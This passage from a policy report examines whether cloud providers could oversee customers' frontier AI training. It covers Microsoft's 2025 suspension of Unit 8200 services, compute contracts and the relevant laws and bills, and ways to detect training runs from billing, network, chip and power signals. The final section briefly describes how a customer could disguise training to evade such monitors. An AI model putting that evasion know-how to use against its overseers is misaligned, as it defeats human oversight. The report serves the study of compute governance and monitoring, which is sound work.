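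Smith announced the decision on 25 September, seven weeks after the article and six weeks after the formal review began. Microsoft had told Israeli officials about a week earlier. While the review was still under way, it disabled specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, but left the rest of its business with the ministry in place. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms.

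By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data. According to the Irish Examiner, the unit took it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as evidence that private companies, like governments, can use "kill switches". The decision cut off the unit's access to the service, but the unit probably still had its data.

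Microsoft finished the inquiry in 2026 without changing its factual findings. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported in June that the company would strengthen the checks it makes before signing contracts related to national security. Microsoft has also created an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected breaches of its policies on developing or deploying its technology.

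The inquiry never established exactly what the stored data contained, because nobody at Microsoft or Covington examined it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after a separate internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had looked at whether its local unit was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems.

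### What would carry over to a training run

The case is good evidence that a cloud company can act without reading a customer's content, and can stop some services without cutting off the customer entirely. Microsoft could presumably shut down a developer's training cluster in the same way and leave the developer's other accounts running. Microsoft's business records would show that the cluster existed, how large it was and how long the customer had used it.

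Those records were useful in 2025 because they could confirm a specific allegation from outside. The Guardian's sources had described where the data was and what the unit was doing with it, and Smith acknowledged that some sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". An employee of a frontier developer could similarly report that the company had ignored a bad test result, and Microsoft might then confirm that the training was continuing. But invoices and emails between the companies probably wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

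Microsoft also had a clear rule to enforce, since it says its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its reviewers had to decide whether the ministry was breaking that rule. To act against a customer's training run, AWS or Google would have to fit its concern under a clause about security risks, illegality or harm, or use a term that lets it end the contract without giving a reason.

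Seven weeks would often be too long, because more than half of a three-month training run could pass between the first allegation and the decision. The provider could suspend the run during its inquiry, but if the allegation proved false, the developer would have lost weeks of work on very expensive equipment.

A developer could also move its weights even more easily than Unit 8200 could move its recordings. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, compared with as much as 8,000 for the phone calls, though the developer would need somewhat more data to resume training where it left off. It would also need another large cluster to continue training, whereas stored recordings remain useful almost anywhere. A cut-off would therefore delay a training run until the developer found another cluster, which could take a long time when chips are scarce.

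Microsoft's reforms could help only in limited ways. A stronger review before signing a contract would give Microsoft a chance to refuse a risky customer, but the review it describes is for national security work. An Azure engineer worried about a customer's model could use the new reporting channel, but the channel is for breaches of Microsoft's policies, so the engineer would need to identify one.

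### Negotiated contracts

Frontier developers buy computing power on a scale that calls for negotiated contracts, which may override the public terms. AWS allows for this in its Service Terms, which apply alongside the Customer Agreement "or other agreement with us governing your use of the Services". A developer spending billions of dollars would want protection against losing its cluster on 30 days' notice, and a provider might want stronger rights than it has over ordinary customers. Readers can't tell from the public terms whether either side got what it wanted.

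The prospectus for SpaceX's share offering, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements that SpaceX signed with Anthropic in May 2026 for computing capacity at its Colossus sites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either company may end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

That notice period is three times as long as the one in AWS's public terms, and long enough for a developer to finish a three-month training run. SpaceX therefore couldn't use this clause to stop a dangerous run quickly. It would need a separate right to suspend service, and the published description covers only termination. The clause also may not apply to all of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity. The monthly payments add up to about $45 billion over three years, but Anthropic's prospectus later put its commitment to SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion. The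 companies have therefore probably made further agreements.

SpaceX could still put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to end the contract. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, mainly for duplicate capacity and for rebuilding its systems. That is roughly two and a half to four months of payments under the contract. SpaceX could use the threat to demand evidence about safety, or to hurt a competitor, since its xAI division develops rival models. Even if SpaceX were acting out of concern for safety, Anthropic might reasonably suspect that it was trying to hurt a competitor.

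Before Anthropic's filing became public, outsiders had to piece together its contracts from its suppliers' disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that those disclosures never listed Anthropic's two largest computing deals, with Google and Amazon, separately. Anthropic has since disclosed its minimum spending with both companies and with Microsoft in its amended prospectus.

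If Anthropic stopped a training run on Amazon's chips for safety reasons, these minimums would still require it to pay Amazon what it had committed, though it could use the chips for other work in the meantime. The figures alone don't show whether Anthropic would owe the same amount if Amazon stopped the run, or on what grounds Amazon could do so.

OpenAI and Amazon announced the value and purpose of their $38 billion contract but didn't publish the text. The contract may give Amazon the same right to suspend service over a security risk as Amazon's public terms do, or a much narrower one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Amazon could stop an OpenAI training run before the model had harmed anyone.

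## What the law requires of companies that host frontier training

Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York place their duties on developers. None of them requires a company to test a model merely because it rents out the computing power used to train it. US export controls apply to hosts, but they depend on who the customer is and how it will use the model, and a host can comply without learning what the model can do.

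| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty on hosts regarding customers' training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | None |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| US export controls | In force | A licence for some training on behalf of customers from China and other listed countries |
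| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on large clusters, and a planned rule on foreign customers |
| Commerce Department rule on cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024; unfinished when the order was revoked | Identity checks and reports on foreign customers' training |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Identity checks, records and the ability to shut down |
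| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026, since revised | None in its sponsors' summary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate in December 2026 | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported |

### Who counts as a provider in Europe

The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. When Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's chips, Anthropic meets both parts of the definition and Amazon meets neither. Amazon would become a provider if it hired another company to develop a model and then sold it under its own name.

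The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on these terms include an example in which a developer uploads its model to another company's online repository and is still the provider. The example concerns a finished model, but it would be odd if a company took on a provider's duties by renting out chips for training when it wouldn't by storing the model.

The Act has two main compute thresholds. The provider of a model trained with at least 10²³ FLOP generally needs technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider also has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also place models trained with less compute in this group. The higher threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, and 3,200 H100 chips could reach it in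 about three months.

A model provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. The Commission may therefore hear from the model provider about a large training run on Google's cloud while the run is still under way. Google has no duty to report the run or to check that the model provider did.

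A voluntary code of practice, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all signed, explains how providers can meet the stricter duties. It calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including lighter tests at chosen points in development, such as after a certain amount of training compute. These tests are closer to a review during training than most of the promises in the companies' own frameworks, but the companies signed as providers, and the tests concern the models they provide.

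European lawmakers seem never to have considered a duty on hosts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that even the lawmakers who wanted the strictest rules did not entertain obligations for compute providers.

Under the guidelines, any company that fine-tunes someone else's model heavily enough becomes a provider, and the threshold is the same one-third that Microsoft's framework uses. Suppose a start-up used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Azure to retrain a systemic-risk model whose original training compute it couldn't find out, then sold the result in Europe. The start-up would be responsible for the evaluation, and Microsoft would have no obligations.

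### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition refers to computing power that the same person "has used, or intends to use" for training. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill shortly before it passed. In the case of Claude, the definition seems to fit Anthropic better than Amazon, although one could argue that Amazon "has trained" Claude because its chips did the arithmetic. Anthropic uses the computing power and its engineers start the run, while Amazon supplies the machines.

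Amazon may well be a frontier developer because of its own models, but that wouldn't make it responsible for Claude. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models". That wording excludes a cloud customer's models, much as the word "their" does in the Seoul commitments.

The framework requirement applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, which wouldn't ordinarily amount to control, and Anthropic's own revenue exceeds the threshold anyway. Affiliation matters more for a start-up with little revenue. If a cloud company controlled the start-up, the cloud company's revenue would put the start-up over the threshold, but the start-up would still be the one required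 to comply.

A start-up without such a parent could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to write a framework. California would still require it to report critical safety incidents and, when it released the model, to publish basic information such as the intended uses. Safe Superintelligence, which trains on Google's chips and plans to release nothing for now, would not have to publish this information until it released such a model. If it crossed the threshold with revenue below $500 million, neither it nor Google would have to give California a safety assessment during training.

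The incident rules also leave out most problems a host might notice. A theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer's weights were stolen from a Google data centre but no one had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that clause. Google would have no duty to report it under SB 53 even if the theft led to a death, because that duty also belongs to the developer.

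A host can still report incidents voluntarily. California's emergency services office must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, so an AWS engineer who learned of a serious incident at a customer could submit one. SB 53 gives such an engineer little protection, because its whistleblower rules cover developers' employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, and late amendments removed contractors from that coverage. Other Californian labour law may protect employees who report legal violations.

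New York's RAISE Act began with different criteria, but its final version adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million, according to CSIS. Like California's law, it places its duties on developers. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. The law, SB 315, requires an audit by an outside evaluator, which California and New York considered and dropped. It regulates evaluators as well as developers, but CSIS lists no duties for compute providers. A host that wanted assurance about a tenant could still use the audit by asking for the auditor's findings as a condition of the contract.

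### Reports to the US government on clusters and foreign customers

The US government tried to regulate hosts directly in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order contained two duties for companies with large data centres.

The first duty applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department set its own threshold, a cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100 chips at the numerical precision typical of training. Officials would have learned from a report that Microsoft had such a cluster, but not which customer was using it or for what.

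For the second duty, the order instructed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Under the interim test, a model qualified if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold.

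The second part would have left a large gap. A foreign developer could reach 10²⁶ operations in three months with 32,000 H100s, which have about a third of the computing power required to meet the cluster threshold. If the data centre had no other chips on the same network, the provider wouldn't have had to report the run.

The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. It combined the training reports with customer identification, which rested on an earlier order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to:

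- keep a written programme for identifying customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control an account), and verify the identity of foreign ones
- collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses
- require its foreign resellers to run similar programmes
- report a foreign customer's covered training run within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it

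A training report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices. The provider wouldn't have had to find out whether the model could write malware. The Commerce Department planned to publish and update technical conditions defining which models were covered, so a provider could have classified a run mainly by its size and type.

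The department could also have restricted particular foreign customers, or accounts from particular countries, if it found they were using American cloud services for malicious hacking. This was the proposal's only real power to stop anyone from using those services, and the government would have decided when to use it.

The rule would have applied to a French company such as Mistral if it trained a large enough model on Azure, but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American. The proposal addressed hosted training only as a matter of foreign access to American computing power, so its reporting duty would not have covered most frontier training on American clouds.

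In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a second rule, which would have turned the duties that Biden's order placed on developers and cluster owners into quarterly reports. The department had finished neither rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reports on foreign training but left the 2021 order on customer identification in place, so the department still had a basis for requiring identity checks alone.

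### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature went further than the federal government in 2024 by passing SB 1047. Its rules for hosts covered both domestic and foreign customers. CSIS found that, of the frontier AI laws and bills it compared, only SB 1047 placed obligations on compute providers.

The bill defined a computing cluster in nearly the same way as Biden's order, with the same thresholds for network speed and total computing power. An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model", one that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. The duties applied even if the operator didn't know that the customer was training anything.

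The two conditions for a covered model could give different answers. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10⁷ hours

At $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $140 million and qualifies. If the price fell below about $1.43, or newer chips cut the cost of the same work by as much, the run would cost under $100 million and no longer qualify, although the model would be just as capable.

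For customers above the threshold, the bill required written policies and procedures covering six duties:

1. Obtain the customer's identity, its business purpose for using the cluster, its means and source of payment, and contact details.
2. Assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.
3. Check the information again, and repeat the assessment, before each further use of that much computing power.
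4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the cluster, with the date and time of each access.
5. Keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.
6. Be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or operate its models.

The second duty was the closest the bill came to a review of customers' training, and it concerned only the customer's intentions. If a developer told Amazon that it planned to train a covered model, Amazon would have recorded the answer and could then have supplied the chips. The bill didn't require Amazon to ask what the model might be able to do, see the developer's test results or refuse the business. It required the developer to write a safety protocol before training began, but didn't require Amazon to check that the protocol existed.

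The sixth duty was also narrower than it sounds, because it required an operator only to be able to shut a customer down, and the bill didn't specify when to do so. The technical requirement might have changed little for AWS, which can already suspend a customer's services under its public terms. It could have affected a negotiated contract that limited the provider's power to interrupt a run, because the provider would still have needed a working way to interrupt it.

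The bill would also have let operators ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of employees' personal information. Operators that broke the rules would have faced fines starting at up to $50,000 for a first violation. That is small compared with a contract worth billions, but the attorney general could have obtained records that no public authority receives now.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. This objection was not about hosts, but it also counts against host duties that begin at a FLOP threshold, since they would miss the same models. It doesn't show that the identity checks were unworkable, and Newsom later signed SB 53, which has both a FLOP threshold and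 a revenue threshold.

CSIS describes the shutdown requirement, which also applied to developers, as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. It found that none of the newer state bills it studied contained such a requirement. SB 53, from the same senator, Scott Wiener, kept the safety framework but left out the chapter on computing clusters.

### When export controls make a host responsible

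American export controls restrict shipments of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but a Chinese company can still train a model on these chips by renting them in Virginia or Malaysia. Since 2009 the Commerce Department has taken the view that providing computing capacity over a network is not in itself an export of the hardware. Cloud companies have therefore generally been able to rent chips to customers they couldn't ship them to.

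In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance on an exception, explaining how existing rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence apply to AI training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The same day, the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide limits on chips and model weights.

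A company may need a licence in three situations:

- It exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud company, knowing that the cloud company will use them to train a model for such a customer.
- A foreign cloud company that already has the chips changes their use, or their user, to such training.
- An American person or company provides support or services, knowing that they will help with such training.

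In all three situations, the supplier must also know that the model is for a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purpose or user. The third situation matters most to Microsoft, Amazon and Google because it doesn't depend on moving a chip across a border. If Google rented a cluster in Iowa to a Chinese company and knew that a Chinese military-intelligence agency would use the resulting model, Google would need a licence. This rule wouldn't require one if the company was training a shopping assistant and Google had no reason to suspect another purpose or user.

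"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. So Google couldn't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask about a suspicious customer. The rule gives a cloud company a reason to identify its customers' parent companies and ask about intended uses, even though it doesn't require a customer-identification programme like the one proposed in 2024.

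The rule would rarely affect the frontier training that Amazon hosts for Anthropic or OpenAI. Both customers are American, and the rule applies only when the supplier knows of a weapons or intelligence use. It isn't triggered just because a model could someday help a stranger build a biological weapon. An American start-up could train a far more dangerous model than a Chinese retailer does without raising any question under the May 2025 guidance.

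Congress has considered closing the rental loophole more directly. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as it does physical exports. The department could then require a licence for renting out chips even if it had not shown that the host knew of a military purpose. But that power would still cover only foreign access to the hardware.

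The government has also used export controls on finished models. According to CSIS, it issued a directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who aren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This suggests that officials will use export law when a model's capabilities worry them, but the directive restricted access to models Anthropic had already trained and didn't require Amazon or Google to examine the next ones.

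### The bills before Congress

Three federal bills would regulate frontier AI much more strictly than the state laws, and all three concentrate on developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no duty for compute providers, but it is short and could have omitted a minor clause, so this is weaker evidence than the definitions in the state laws.

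The best evidence concerns the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), large frontier developers would have to write, follow and publish a safety framework. Private "independent verification organisations", licensed by the regulator, would check developers. The regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds so that the law covered the developers whose activities posed catastrophic risk. This would let it exempt smaller developers, but not add companies that host training.

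A low revenue threshold can matter as much as the FLOP threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. Under that draft, a well-funded start-up with no product could have rented a frontier-scale cluster and escaped even the lighter duties that California imposes on it.

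The House referred the original FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, so the government would decide whether to approve a model only after it had been trained.

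The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, could affect hosts the most, although it doesn't name them. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on capability growth or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

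Computing power is one of the main inputs to a training run. If CAISI limited how much Anthropic could use, Amazon might have the best independent record of whether Anthropic had complied. The reported provision would bind the developer, and CAISI would presumably rely on its evaluators and the developer's own figures. A later regulation could require the host to provide its usage records as a check, which would be a much smaller demand than a review of the model.

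The draft also includes an emergency power, which Jacobs's office described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The obvious way to use it would be an order to the developer. If the developer refused or had lost control of the model, officials could turn to the cloud company. AWS's public terms already allow it to end a contract at a government's request, though a negotiated contract might not. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

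Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required this of both developers and cluster operators. The operator's switch is a useful backup because it cuts off the machines without relying on the developer's software.

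At least one bill in the U.S. Congress has explicitly addressed hosts. S. 5616, a Senate bill from the previous Congress, had a section on oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and infrastructure as a service. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The current bills will also lapse if they haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and could add hosts to the text.

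States could also act before Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress passed one of these bills as written, California could still revive the computing-cluster duties its legislature approved in 2024.

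## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's training run

Amazon can tell from its own records that Anthropic has rented a very large cluster, and can estimate how much computing Anthropic has done there. With more effort, it can probably tell whether the cluster is training a model or answering users. But it can't tell what the model can do unless Anthropic shares its test results or the model itself.

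| What the provider may want to know | Main signal | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Who is paying | Account, contract and payment records | Good for a large negotiated contract, weaker for an ordinary account |
| How many chips the customer has, and for how long | Billing and reservation records | Very good, because the provider assigns the machines |
| Total compute | Billing records combined with chip use, or with power as a rough substitute | Good as an upper limit; the best estimate depends on how hard the chips work |
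| Type of job | Chip use, network traffic and power | Good in tests on undisguised work, with little public evidence at frontier scale |
| What the model can do | None | The customer has to supply the evidence |

### Who is paying, and for how many chips

A cloud provider has its customers' names, billing addresses and payment details, and the IP addresses they log in from. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this. Fake details are a much bigger problem with small accounts opened with a credit card than with a tenant that negotiates a contract worth billions of dollars and sends its engineers to help plan the cluster. Even with such a tenant, the invoice may not show who ultimately controls the company.

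The provider knows more surely which chips a customer has, because it must record which machines each customer rents, and for how long, to charge for them. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these records. The provider also built the network, so it knows whether the chips have the fast connections that frontier training needs.

### How the provider can estimate total compute

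Heim and colleagues call the next step "compute accounting". The provider multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × average utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that the chip achieves on average. It is well below 100% in training because chips wait for data and for each other, and because runs stop and restart after faults.

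Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and average utilisation is 40%:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Billing records supply everything in this calculation except the utilisation. If the provider has to guess it, the estimate moves in proportion:

| Average utilisation | Estimated total |
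|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100% (the theoretical limit) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A run on a cluster this large passes the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP unless utilisation falls below about 13%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. But with 32,000 chips, the run reaches the threshold at about 40% utilisation, and a provider that could only estimate utilisation at between 30% and 50% wouldn't know whether the run had passed it.

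Sometimes the chip count and rental time on an invoice are enough to tell whether a training run crossed a compute threshold. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those chips could have performed at most 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run was therefore below 10²⁶ FLOP but, at any plausible utilisation, above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

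The peak speed is also uncertain. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the customer would need only about 38,000, so their estimate implies a much lower peak. Peak speed depends on the exact version of the chip and on how precisely it stores numbers. Many training chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The provider knows which chips it installed, but the customer chooses the number format.

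Billing also doesn't show how the customer divides its chips among jobs. The 100,000 chips in the example could have done one run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three consecutive runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP each, or a smaller run while also running a service for millions of users. Heim and colleagues therefore treat a customer's total compute as an upper limit on any single job.

The provider can narrow the estimate by measuring how hard the chips are working. AI chips have counters that record the operations they perform, and some providers already collect readings of chip use to keep their services running well. But a frontier tenant usually runs its own software on whole machines, so the provider may need the tenant's cooperation or a separate way to reach the counters. Power use is easier to measure from outside, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would first have to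 calibrate its readings for each type of chip. Even a perfect count of operations would include failed attempts and side experiments that contributed nothing to the final model.

#### Checking the estimate against the developer's own figure

The developer can calculate the same total in another way. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a typical language model performs about six operations per weight, two to make its prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

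6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights count. The developer knows these numbers, but the cloud provider normally doesn't.

The European Commission's AI Act guidelines (2025) include a "hardware-based approach" to estimating training compute. A developer can either track its chip usage or work from the model's architecture, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

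*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), suggests verifying a developer's declared figure by checking whether the two methods agree. It adds that compute providers could potentially verify usage without seeing proprietary information. If Anthropic declared 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run and Amazon's records suggested 3.1 × 10²⁶, Amazon would have good reason to believe the declaration. If Anthropic declared only 3 × 10²⁵, Amazon could ask what the rest of the compute had been used for.

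### How training differs from other work

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies use workload classification, which means inferring what kind of job a customer is running from signals the provider already has. The simplest version uses only scale, because a customer with tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network is much more likely to be training a large model than a customer with fifty.

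Finer methods rely on the regular pattern of training. In a large run, thousands of chips spend weeks repeating the same cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating the weights. Their use stays fairly constant, and they send little traffic to the internet. When chips answer users, their load rises and falls with the requests.

Under the process that Heim and colleagues outlined, a provider would:

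1. List the clusters it offers that are large enough for frontier training.
2. Collect labelled examples of different jobs on those clusters.
3. Write rules, or train a classifier, to tell the jobs apart.
4. Ask each large customer what it plans to run.
5. Compare the answer with the signals, and follow up if they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Heim and colleagues had encouraging but limited evidence. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs had distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

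### Tests of workload classification in 2025 and 2026

#### Network traffic

The most realistic test comes from Huawei Cloud, a Chinese cloud company that wanted to find out why training jobs were slow. Its engineers could see which machines a customer had rented, but not how many jobs the customer was running or which machines each job used. Jiang and colleagues worked out both from network switches' records of which machine sent data to which, how much and when.

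Their method works because chips in the same training job communicate with each other and not with chips in other jobs. The software puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. From one minute of traffic among 2,880 chips, it correctly identified 19 training jobs. For five other jobs of 1,024 chips each, it identified how the customer had divided the work among the chips. In a further test, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

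This shows that a commercial provider can follow training closely without touching the customer's code. However, the platform was dedicated to training, so the software had to sort chips into jobs but didn't have to distinguish training from other work. For privacy reasons, the researchers checked their results only on jobs from Huawei's internal tenants, who had no reason to hide anything.

#### Readings from the chips

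*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether basic readings from the chips were enough to recognise training. The researchers recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it worked almost as well on types of chip that weren't in its training data.

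It also mistook about 3% of the other work for training. Suppose a provider applied it to 1,000 jobs that weren't training and 10 that were, and the same error rates held for whole jobs. The provider would flag about 30 of the non-training jobs and all or nearly all of the training jobs, so about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. It could avoid most of these false flags by first excluding every customer without a frontier-scale cluster. But the largest machines tested had eight chips, so the study provides little direct evidence about clusters of 100,000.

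Accuracy also depends on collecting the right readings. *OmniPilot* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on shared clusters, drew on the routine records of 500,000 jobs. These records showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it used. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as likely to have used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. They could have looked for more in users' job scripts but chose not to for privacy reasons. A provider that keeps only ordinary administrative records may therefore need new monitoring before it can classify jobs.

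#### Power

A provider can measure a chip's power draw without relying on software that the customer controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. The weight update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise.

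*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to detect training without needing examples of it. The operator declares what a chip will do, the checker records the chip's supply current during that work, and software then flags later readings that differ. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It could suit a customer that rents chips only to serve models and has promised not to train on them.

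Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault.

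Measuring the whole building's power avoids needing a sensor on every chip. In a large run, the chips all calculate together and then all exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this pattern and built software to follow it as the rhythm drifted. Given at least two meter readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

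These results come from a simulated data centre, not a real one. The simulation gave one main job 90% of the AI computing power, which fits a campus with a single frontier tenant better than a building with hundreds of customers. The software detects a regular rhythm, so any other load with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

### Why classification may get harder

A customer can make its training harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari found that detection fell when they disguised the work, to below half in the hardest case. But disguise usually makes training slower or less efficient, and even a modest loss is expensive on a frontier cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to disguise their training today, since they openly announce contracts for training capacity. A provider can ask them what they are running and use the signals to check the answer.

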